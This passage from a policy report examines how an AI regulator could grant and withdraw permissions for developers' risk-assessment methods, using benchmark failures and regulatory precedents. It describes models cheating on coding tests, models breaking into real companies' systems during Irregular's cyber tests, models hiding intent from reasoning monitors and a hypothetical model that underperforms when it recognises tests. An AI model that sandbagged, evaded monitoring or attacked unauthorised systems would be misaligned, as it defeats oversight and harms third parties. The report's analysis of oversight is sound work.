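OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks, and human engineers flagged 249. The engineers were more than twice as likely as the automated review to report tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Both benchmarks took their tasks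 from such histories, so the replacement kept one source of the original's errors. A regulator that retires a method should check that the replacement takes its tasks from a different source.

The test set-up made the difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other set-up also keeps its hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize tested both at several levels of reasoning effort:

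| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Set-up with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model with no reasoning effort and good memory beat the same model at full effort without good memory. A developer following the Code's elicitation rules would have to use the second set-up, because customers can use those features too.

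These cases concern benchmarks of ability, not developers' risk assessments, and evaluators are more likely to write about methods that failed than about methods that worked. Not all of the cases show a fault that affects every model equally. METR's scoring rule distorted results much less for models that rarely cheated, so in terms of the earlier error split, much of the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol was an interaction between model and method. SWE-bench's faulty tests applied to every model that took them, and permission for each method depends on faults being shared in this way.

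### One contractor and four developers

Developers can also share a fault because they hire the same tester. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during cyber tests run with Irregular, an outside security company.

Irregular had designed the tests around a fictional company. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), the company's name overlapped with a real internet domain through human error, and some test environments had internet access by mistake. In May, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies, guessing passwords in one run and using login details from public code repositories in two others. Google said that Gemini stopped when it determined that the systems were real. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Meta's model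 exploited a weakness in another company's online service. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and Irregular attributed the breach to the same problem as in Anthropic's case.

Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company deliberately ran its models without cyber safeguards. Good elicitation requires running models without them, so mistakes in the test environment become more dangerous when a developer follows the method properly.

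Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told all four developers about the fault in late July. Anthropic disclosed it publicly on 30 July, OpenAI and Meta in the following week, and Google on 18 September. A regulator that relied on public disclosures would have known about the fault for seven weeks before learning that Google was affected.

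None of the four units would have caught this, because each permission belongs to a single developer. The earlier breakdown of error also has no component for contractors. A regulator could add one by recording in each method permission who built the test environment and who ran the tests. When one developer reports a fault, the regulator could then contact every developer that uses the same contractor that day. It could also require contractors to report faults to it directly. The published accounts concern containment and do not report any wrong scores, but a run in which a model attacks the wrong company may also measure the model's ability badly.

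### Accepting a method separately from its users

Regulators in other fields approve a method once and let many companies use it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this with topical reports. A company that makes reactor fuel might submit a report on its method for predicting how hot the fuel gets in an accident. NRC staff evaluate the method and list the limits and conditions under which it is acceptable. A plant operator can then cite the report in its own licence application. The NRC does not review the method again, but the operator must show that its plant meets the conditions.

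An AI regulator could likewise accept a method once and then give each developer its own permission to use it. If a developer applied a sound method badly, the regulator would withdraw that developer's permission. If the method itself was faulty, the regulator would withdraw its acceptance, which would end every permission based on it.

Approved methods can contain errors for years. Uranium fuel conducts heat less well the longer it stays in a reactor, and several older computer codes that the NRC had approved did not account for this. The NRC warned operators about this omission in 2009, and in 2011 it warned that some accident calculations could be underestimating temperatures as a result.

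NRC rules already covered such errors. If the errors and changes since the last accepted analysis shift the peak temperature of the fuel's metal casing by more than 50°F (about 28°C), the operator has 30 days to report them and propose a schedule for reanalysis. Operators must add up the absolute sizes of the shifts, so opposite errors do not cancel. Suppose Pellworth found that faulty tasks lowered its scores by 6 points and lenient scoring raised them by 5. The net error would be 1 point, but the total under this rule would be 11, more than the safety margin of 10. Counting both errors in full is sensible because a new model could be affected by only one of the faults.

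The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly qualifies tools for drug development, such as blood or urine tests, for a stated context of use. Any drug company can then rely on the tool in that context without the FDA reconsidering whether it is suitable. In 2008 the agency accepted seven urine markers of kidney damage for studies in rats, but it did not qualify a panel of kidney markers for early trials in healthy people until 2018. The FDA can also change or withdraw a qualification when new information undermines it. An AI regulator could likewise treat chatbots and long-running agents as separate contexts, and require new evidence before a method approved for one was used for the other.

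Unlike either precedent, laboratory accreditation includes a check that the organization is competent to carry out the method. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, an accreditation body assesses a laboratory for particular tests, so a water laboratory accredited only to measure lead cannot claim accreditation for counting bacteria. Before using a standard method, a laboratory must verify that it can perform the method properly. If it modifies the method or uses it outside its intended scope, it must validate the new use. Laboratories also compare their results on identical samples.

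An AI regulator could run the same kind of comparison by giving several test teams a model with a known ability and seeing which teams detect that ability. The regulator would also need to inspect test environments, because Irregular made its mistakes in setting up its tests, and a review of its written method might not have revealed them.

### When a stronger model outgrows a method

A method that is valid when the regulator accepts it can fail a few months later, even if no one changes it. One cause is that models begin to score near the test's maximum. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks in its suite that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human completion times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Its progress report for February (METR, 2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated. The Decoder notes that only five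 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, which makes measurements in that range unstable.

Longer tasks would help only briefly. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons grew about sixfold in nine months, or doubled every three and a half months. At that pace, a suite with tasks twice as long would last about three and a half months more.

A risk assessment can be correct even if the method has a ceiling. If the danger threshold is well below the ceiling, a model that reaches the ceiling has clearly crossed the threshold and needs the safeguards. The method fails when the threshold is near or above the length of the longest task, for example when the regulator must distinguish a dangerous model from an extremely dangerous one. A permission could therefore lapse for any model whose uncertainty range extends past the longest task. By METR's usual scoring, the 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol ran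 from 5 to 40 hours, and METR's suite had no tasks over 30 hours. The method would not have been valid for that model even without the dispute over cheating.

Methods that depend on reading a model's reasoning can stop being reliable without warning, because a model that stops revealing its intentions gets a cleaner result than one that reveals them. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is already less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the risk of evasion might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It still called for auditing techniques that go beyond reading the reasoning. In its June evaluation, METR said it could become more worried about future models that showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

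A regulator could track this decline by having evaluators instruct a model to misbehave in some runs and measuring the share $d$ that the monitor catches. If the monitor then flags nothing in $n$ ordinary runs, the true rate of misbehaviour could, with 95% confidence, still be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n\,d}.$$

If a monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour flags nothing in 10,000 runs, the result rules out misbehaviour rates above 0.03%. If a new model's reasoning reveals so little that the monitor catches only 10%, the same result rules out only rates above 0.3%. The permission could lapse when $d$, the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches, falls below a set value. However, $d$ is probably an overestimate, because a model that misbehaves on its own initiative may hide it better than one instructed to misbehave.

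### Retiring a method

Every permission should expire, perhaps after a year, as car emissions certificates do, so that the developer or contractor has to show that the method still works. Between reviews, the permission should lapse for any model outside the method's range of validity, and the regulator should suspend the method if the answers to its tests have leaked into training data.

The part at fault determines how difficult it is to correct the old results:

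| Part at fault | How the developer corrects old results | What happens to existing judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring or statistics | Recalculates from records of the original runs | They stay in force briefly, unless the correction could move a model across the threshold |
| Elicitation | Runs the models again | Interim safeguards apply, and models nearest the threshold go first |
| Test set | Removes broken tasks and, if too few remain, writes new ones | The default obligation applies where safety rests on a low score |
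| Range of validity | Uses another accepted method | Judgements on older models inside the range remain |

METR could fix its statistical mistake without testing any model again, while ARC Prize could not work out the 99.9% figure from runs in the standard set-up. Developers should have to keep complete records of every test run, so that mistakes can be corrected without retesting where possible.

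A replacement method also needs to overlap with the old one for a time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR labels its time-horizon method by version and publishes its analysis code. A regulator could require assessments of the same few models under both the old and new methods, so that it could tell whether results changed because of the method or the models.

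EU law has also ended the Advanced Measurement Approach for all banks, which had let them use their own models to calculate capital for losses from events such as fraud and system failures. The EBA's report removes its references to the approach for this reason. Every bank could switch to a standard calculation, but AI developers don't yet have such a fallback.

### Gaming an approved method

Publishing an approved method shows developers what to train for. If the method tests for dangerous abilities, the permission gives them a reason to seek low scores, rather than the high ones they want on coding benchmarks. Pellworth could train a model to fail at the kinds of hacking task in the approved set and leave closely related skills intact. The model would score lower but remain almost as useful to criminals.

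Keeping some tasks secret helps to detect a model trained to fail the published ones, because it should do noticeably better on the secret tasks. METR made a similar comparison to look for models that had seen its tasks in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones alone. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the gap came from the small number of tasks, including a few on optimisation that suited the model. A gap therefore justifies an investigation but does not prove that a developer trained its model for the test.

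A developer with several approved methods can also choose the most lenient. Suppose three methods are all correct on average, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 6 points. If Pellworth runs all three and submits the lowest score, that score will be about 5 points too low on average, which uses up half the safety margin. Pellworth should have to name its method before testing and report every result.

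A developer could also choose a weak set-up within one method. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's surprisingly low scores and found that the test set-up was lowering them. A developer that wanted a low score would have no reason to investigate. The elicitation rules should therefore require at least the best set-up that the developer offers customers or uses in its publicity.

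Even a properly run method can mislead if the developer uses it to answer the wrong question. ARC Prize uses its standard set-up to compare models under equal conditions, so its scores would be poor evidence of the most a model can do. People also mix up these two kinds of score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the two scores in a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, came from different set-ups. METR warns that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work on its own, so Pellworth could not use a 12-hour horizon to argue that its agent would stop being dangerous after 12 hours.

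The agent-task method has this weakness because Pellworth uses it in two domains. The tasks may be a good measure of whether a model can break into a network but a poor measure of whether it would do so without permission. As with the FDA's context of use, the acceptance should state the question that the method is used to answer. Pellworth's permission might then cover five cyber judgements but only part of each loss-of-control judgement.

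### One method for many developers

Sharing methods could save the regulator a lot of work. If 15 developers each used three methods of their own, it would have 45 to review. Suppose a thorough review takes 12 months of one person's time, twice as long as the model review in the earlier example. The reviews would then take 540 months, but the EU's 36 evaluators have only 432 months between them in a year. If the developers shared six accepted methods, reviewing them would take 72 months. Checking that each developer can apply its methods, at one month for each of the 45 permissions, would bring the total to 117 months.

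Developers who share a method can all make the same mistake. Suppose 15 developers assess the same risk, and each method has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw that the review missed. On average, three developers will use a flawed method whether or not they share one. With separate methods, there is a 96% chance that at least one developer's method is flawed. With a shared method, that chance falls to 20%, but a flaw would affect all 15. Sharing is worse if 15 simultaneous failures do more than 15 times the harm of a single one, for example because criminals can switch to any other model and find the same weakness.

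On the other hand, a flaw in a shared method is easier to find. If one independent check by a different procedure has a 10% chance of exposing it, 15 such checks, one at each developer, have a 79% chance. Developers could also jointly pay for a more careful review than any of them would fund alone.

Once the regulator finds the flaw, it has to withdraw acceptance of the method for everyone. If developers must then by default have their models tested by a government laboratory that can handle two a month, 15 developers with one urgent model each would wait up to seven and a half months. A regulator that expected such a queue might leave the flawed method in force.

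It could shorten the queue by accepting two methods for each question, built by different teams from different sources of tasks, and dividing the developers between them. A flaw in one method would then send seven or eight developers to the laboratory instead of 15. Running both methods on a few of the same models would also expose some flaws before an incident did. Reviewing 12 methods instead of six would raise the total to 189 months of work, still about a third of what 45 separate methods would need.

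## Combining a firm-wide requirement with narrower permissions

A regulator could also grant one permission for everything a developer does. The regulator would examine how Pellworth runs its safety work and then rely on all 20 of Pellworth's judgements. This is the only unit of permission aimed at the developer part of the error split set out earlier.

### The argument for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large AI developers, not particular models or uses. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced AI.

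Ball and Ramakrishnan think that laws aimed at models go out of date too quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and they say it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's vetoed SB 1047. Drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, *Beyond Training* (2026) lists other ways a developer can reach frontier ability with a small training run: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or expanding a model it already has.

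Some dangers also don't come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a powerful algorithm, or a developer might quietly abolish the internal body that guards against such thefts. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a skilled agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons and a weaker model that has that knowledge. The two could be dangerous together although neither is dangerous alone, and assessing each model separately would miss this.

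Their most useful point for a permission system is that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one triggers stricter rules. A permission that ends when Pellworth reports bad news would create the same incentive. A company-wide duty to search and report would counter it, because the duty would apply whatever Pellworth found.

A company-wide duty also makes it less important to define what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer report at regular intervals on any major new abilities in the models it is training, storing or deploying, and report big decisions between those reports. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, favours regulating companies partly because product rules miss models that a developer uses only internally.

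### Objections to the company as a unit

A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements, for example with the common-control tests in banking law, and that evasion would be obvious among the five to ten US firms at the frontier. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers that spend far less, and admit they have no very good answer to it.

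That objection is weaker against a permission system, because the law can use one boundary for duties and another for permissions. A small developer could fall under the default obligation because its model is dangerous and then apply for permission like anyone else. California's SB 53 already combines two boundaries. According to the Center for Data Innovation, it defines frontier models by training computation but applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

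Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss who should have duties, not permissions that a regulator can withdraw, and the company is a poor unit for withdrawal. Under the earlier rule, with harm five times the cost, withdrawing a permission that covers 20 judgements is worthwhile only if a fault found in one has at least a 16% chance of affecting each of the other 19. A broken biology test would not reach that threshold, so the regulator would leave the permission in place.

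*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues for registering each frontier model, partly so that the government can halt sales of a single model. Developers would disclose a model's size, training data, tests and known risks to the government in confidence, and commercial buyers would have to check that the model was registered. The scheme sets no safety standard, but suspending one model's registration would leave the developer's other models on sale, which suspending a company-wide permission would not.

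### The FDA's attempt to approve companies

Medical software changes often, so between 2017 and 2022 the FDA tested whether a thorough appraisal of the manufacturer could replace some of the review of each product. *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (FDA, 2022) reports the results.

Much of the trouble was legal. The agency limited the pilot to nine companies because, by law, it needs approval from the White House budget office to ask ten or more for the same information, and it couldn't require those nine to supply extra information. It could formally use the new approach only for novel devices, so it had few to study. Any special conditions it set would also have applied to other manufacturers' equivalent products. Al-Faruque (2022), in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, describes an expert who felt vindicated because he had warned the agency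 early on that it lacked the authority.

New legislation could fix those problems, but the FDA also concluded that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that such reviews were especially valuable for novel and higher-risk ones. It said it needed further work to identify even low-risk devices for which a company appraisal would be enough. Frontier models are novel, and some of their possible harms are far worse than those of most medical software, so an AI regulator should expect company appraisals to shorten its model reviews but not replace them.

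The pilot also suggests how to appraise a company. The FDA learned more from data on how well development processes worked over time than from written procedures alone. The data included defects, complaints and how often a company had to reverse a release. But the FDA's early appraisals had no fixed criteria, and their results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. An AI regulator should publish its criteria before appraising developers, and could ask for records such as how often outside testers overturned a developer's conclusion.

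### Audits of developers and permissions for auditors

With SB 315, enacted in 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). WSGR Data Advisor reports that the auditor must see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a summary within 30 days.

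Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden says it covers compliance with the Act's obligations and the developer's internal controls, while DLA Piper (2026) says it covers compliance with the section on safety frameworks. On DLA Piper's narrower reading, an auditor mainly checks whether a developer has a legally compliant framework and follows it. If Pellworth's framework set a danger threshold too high, Pellworth could probably still pass the audit by following the framework.

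In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 directs a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation on grounds such as conflicts of interest or misstatements in audit reports. Developers don't have to hire a designated auditor, and in a lawsuit over harm, an audit is relevant but not conclusive, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors, and an auditor can be removed from it for a violation, according to CalMatters.

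California has therefore created something close to a revocable permission, but it applies to auditors. An earlier version of SB 813 came closer to a permission for developers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that private bodies would have certified individual models and applications and could have withdrawn certification. If a certified model caused harm, its developer would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, though a claimant could have rebutted that presumption. The legislature removed the presumption before passing the bill.

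Developers could also audit themselves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) proposes an audit team that reports directly to the board. It compares audits of models, of the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring) and of governance, meaning who can stop a release and how staff raise concerns. It estimates that model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities but cost the most and go out of date fastest, while governance audits cost the least and stay current longest. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest checking governance across the company and models' dangerous abilities more narrowly.

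### The training run

None of the units so far takes effect before a developer has a model to assess, but a model can do harm during training if it has internet access or the developer's staff start using unfinished copies. The regulator could therefore make the training run a unit of permission. Before starting or continuing a long run of reinforcement learning, the developer would submit a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the run is safe under stated conditions. Permission would let that safety case replace a default obligation, such as having a government team watch the run.

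Permission for a training run would be easier to withdraw than permission for a released model. Pausing a run leaves expensive chips idle and delays a product, but no customer loses a service. OpenAI's 2026 pause in training its most capable systems shows that a developer can survive a pause.

The main weakness is that the developer has to predict abilities that the run has not yet produced. It could partly address this by testing checkpoints during training and stopping if a score passes a stated limit. The regulator would also have to define a run, which raises the same questions Ball and Ramakrishnan ask about counting training computation. A failed run may restart from an earlier checkpoint, and future models may keep learning after release. Pellworth could divide one long run into several short ones, so the rules would have to cover all training of the same weights, as they would for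 updates to a released model. A safety case for training also covers little of how customers might misuse the finished model, so the developer would still need its pre-release assessments.

### A layered design

One option is to assign each kind of finding to the unit where it carries over best. The earlier calculation gives some support to this, since evidence from a wide and a narrow level together predicted unchecked errors better than either did alone. The layers might be:

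| Layer | What the regulator decides | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Firm-wide requirement | Whether the developer is honest, keeps full test records, reports incidents and runs secure test environments | More random checks after small failures, and the end of all permissions after deception |
| Method within a domain | Whether a method answers the question for one domain, with a threshold the regulator accepts | Judgements that rely on the method in that domain stop counting |
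| Inheritance within a family | Whether a model may reuse ability findings from a fully assessed reference model | The model needs its own full assessment |
| Material changes | Whether a changed model needs permission before release | Customers go back to the approved version |

Suppose Pellworth has permission to use agent tasks to assess cyber offence and wants to release the update with better tool use. The update belongs to family A, so Pellworth could reuse the large model's weapons findings if the new tools don't help with weapons, but it would still repeat the behaviour tests. The new tools are a material change for cyber offence and loss of control, so Pellworth would need a decision from the regulator on those two domains. The firm-wide requirement would let the regulator inspect the records behind all of this.

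### Counting the decisions

Suppose Pellworth releases its five models in one year and has added laboratory trials for weapons, simulated networks for cyber offence and staged scenarios for loss of control to its three earlier methods. That makes six methods. Agent tasks serve two domains, so there are seven combinations of method and domain. Assume also that:

- every permission is new;
- each judgement relies on all the methods used in its domain;
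- each release comes from one training run;
- the update's tools are the only material change.

| Design | Decisions | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | One permission for the company |
| Domain | 4 | One for each domain |
| Model | 5 | One for each release |
| Model family | 5 | Two permissions and three checks that a later model belongs |
| Training run | 5 | One for each run, plus any that Pellworth abandons |
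| Assessment method | 6 | One for each method |
| Layered | 13 | One firm-wide, seven methods within domains, two reference models, two inheritance checks and one material change |
| Every model in every domain | 20 | The full grid |

If Pellworth released 13 models a year from the same two families, the full grid would grow to 52 decisions and the layered design to 21, because each extra release would need one decision instead of four.

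At the rates used earlier, a full model review takes six person-months, reviewing a method takes twelve, checking that a developer can apply an accepted method takes one, and a family check takes half a person-month. Suppose the firm-wide layer takes one person-month, because an outside auditor does most of it, and the update takes half as long as a full review, because its tools affect two of the four domains. Pellworth's decisions would then take 24 person-months. Fifteen developers like it would take 360, and reviewing six shared methods would add 72.

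The layered design would take 432 months of evaluator time, which is all the time the EU's 36 evaluators have in a year. Permission for each model would take 450 months, and permission for each family about 200. If accepted methods halved the time for each reference model, the layered total would fall to 342. If every developer insisted on its own six methods, it would rise above 1,300, so the layered design is feasible only if developers share methods.

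### Three faults

In the following examples, the regulator discovers a fault in one judgement and has to decide what to withdraw:

- A scoring error counts successful agent runs as failures, which makes all ten agent-task judgements too optimistic. The regulator discovers it in the large model's cyber assessment.
- The update recognises tests and holds back, which makes the four judgements about it unreliable. The regulator discovers this in its cyber assessment.
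- Pellworth set its biology threshold at 65 when it should have been 50. All five weapons judgements use it, and the regulator discovers the problem in the large model's.

Each cell below shows what the regulator withdraws, how many faulty judgements stay in force, and how many sound ones are lost. In designs with a single unit, the regulator withdraws the permission covering the judgement where the fault was found.

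| Design | Scoring error | Update holds back | Biology threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whole company: 0 / 10 | Whole company: 0 / 16 | Whole company: 0 / 15 |
| Model | Large model: 8 / 2 | Update: 0 / 0 | Large model: 4 / 3 |
| Model family | Family A: 4 / 6 | Family A: 0 / 8 | Family A: 2 / 9 |
| Domain | Cyber: 5 / 0 | Cyber: 3 / 4 | Weapons: 0 / 0 |
| Assessment method | Agent tasks: 0 / 0 | Agent tasks: 2 / 8 | Question sets: 0 / 0 |
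| Every model in every domain | Large model, cyber: 9 / 0 | Update, cyber: 3 / 0 | Large model, weapons: 4 / 0 |
| Layered, cause known | Agent tasks in both domains: 0 / 0 | The update's approval: 0 / 0 | Both weapons methods: 0 / 0 |
| Layered, cause not known | Agent tasks in cyber: 5 / 0 | Agent tasks in cyber: 3 / 4 | Question sets in weapons: 0 / 0 |

(Under the assumptions, permission for each training run would give the same figures as permission for each model.)

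The layered design does perfectly when the regulator knows the cause, but only because it has a layer for each of these three faults. If the regulator doesn't know the cause, the design does no better than domain permissions, which need four decisions instead of 13. Over the three faults, method permissions leave a total of two faulty judgements in force, while the layered design leaves none if the cause is known and eight if it isn't. If the regulator identifies the cause with probability $q$, the layered design leaves $8(1-q)$ on average, which is fewer than method permissions leave only when $q$ is above 75%. This threshold would change with different faults.

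Method permissions handle the wrong biology threshold slightly less well than they appear to. Pellworth would still have permission to use laboratory trials, so it could reassess its models with those and apply the same threshold. Under the layered design, the regulator could prevent this by withdrawing both weapons permissions at once, because it accepts the threshold along with each method.

An audit of governance alone would probably have missed all three faults. The firm-wide requirement would help indirectly, because complete test records would let the regulator see whether correcting a score changed the results for one model or for all of them.

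### The case against layering

The layered design gives Pellworth and the regulator more room to dispute the cause of an incident. Pellworth would want to attribute the fault to the layer with the mildest consequence. For example, it would blame one update's training because it would rather lose that update than its agent-task permissions. The regulator could presume the wider cause until Pellworth proved the narrower one, but proof could take months. If the regulator suspended every judgement that shared a model family, domain or method with the large model's cyber judgement, it would suspend 16 of the 20, nearly as many as under a company-wide permission.

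The layers can also conflict. An auditor might find that Pellworth followed its framework while the regulator's biologists found the threshold in that framework too high. Pellworth could then argue that it had relied on a clean audit. Basel's tests of the bank, the desk and the risk factor also apply simultaneously, but most have numerical limits and fixed consequences, so it's usually clear what to do when the results conflict. AI regulators don't have comparable limits, so the law would have to state that passing one layer never excuses a failure in another.

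Reviewers at one layer may also assume that those at another have checked something. The FDA saw a version of this problem when staff used information about manufacturers to review their products. Reviewers could work with a short statement that the company had passed or with a full report, but summaries of intermediate length raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen the appraisal. In a layered permission system for AI, the team reviewing a model would need either a simple statement that the company had passed the firm-wide audit or access to the whole file.

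Layering also requires the regulator to decide what counts as a model, a family and a material change, which a firm-wide rule was meant to avoid. Developers could exploit the boundaries of each definition. A regulator with few staff might do better to start with the firm-wide requirement and method permissions for cyber offence, where it can repeat the tests itself, and leave everything else under the default obligation.

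### The units compared

These ratings are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Unit | Administrability | Error tracking | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Fair: one decision to grant, but too disruptive to withdraw | Poor: catches company-wide optimism but removes many sound judgements with every other fault | Good: regulators can look through subsidiaries |
| Training run | Poor: developers start many runs and can't know the results in advance | Fair: catches danger during training but says little about misuse after release | Poor: a developer can split a long run into short ones |
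| Model | Poor: a full review for each release uses up the staff | Fair: catches a change in one model but misses faults in shared tests | Fair: relabelling is easy, but records of the weights expose it |
| Model family | Good: one full review for each base model and short checks for the rest | Fair: findings about ability carry over better than findings about behaviour | Poor: a developer can stretch the family or pick a lenient reference model |
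| Risk domain | Fair: few permissions, but each requires trust in tests of future models | Fair: catches a wrong threshold but misses test recognition | Fair: a developer can reclassify a risk unless the regulator defines the domains |
| Assessment method | Fair: each review is long, but developers can share the result | Good: scoring and set-up faults affect every model that takes the test | Fair: a developer can train for known tests, and secret tasks only partly prevent it |
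| Layered design | Poor: 13 decisions for one developer, and disputes between layers | Good if the regulator can identify the cause, otherwise no better than domains | Fair: outside checks limit cheating, but a developer can blame the mildest layer |
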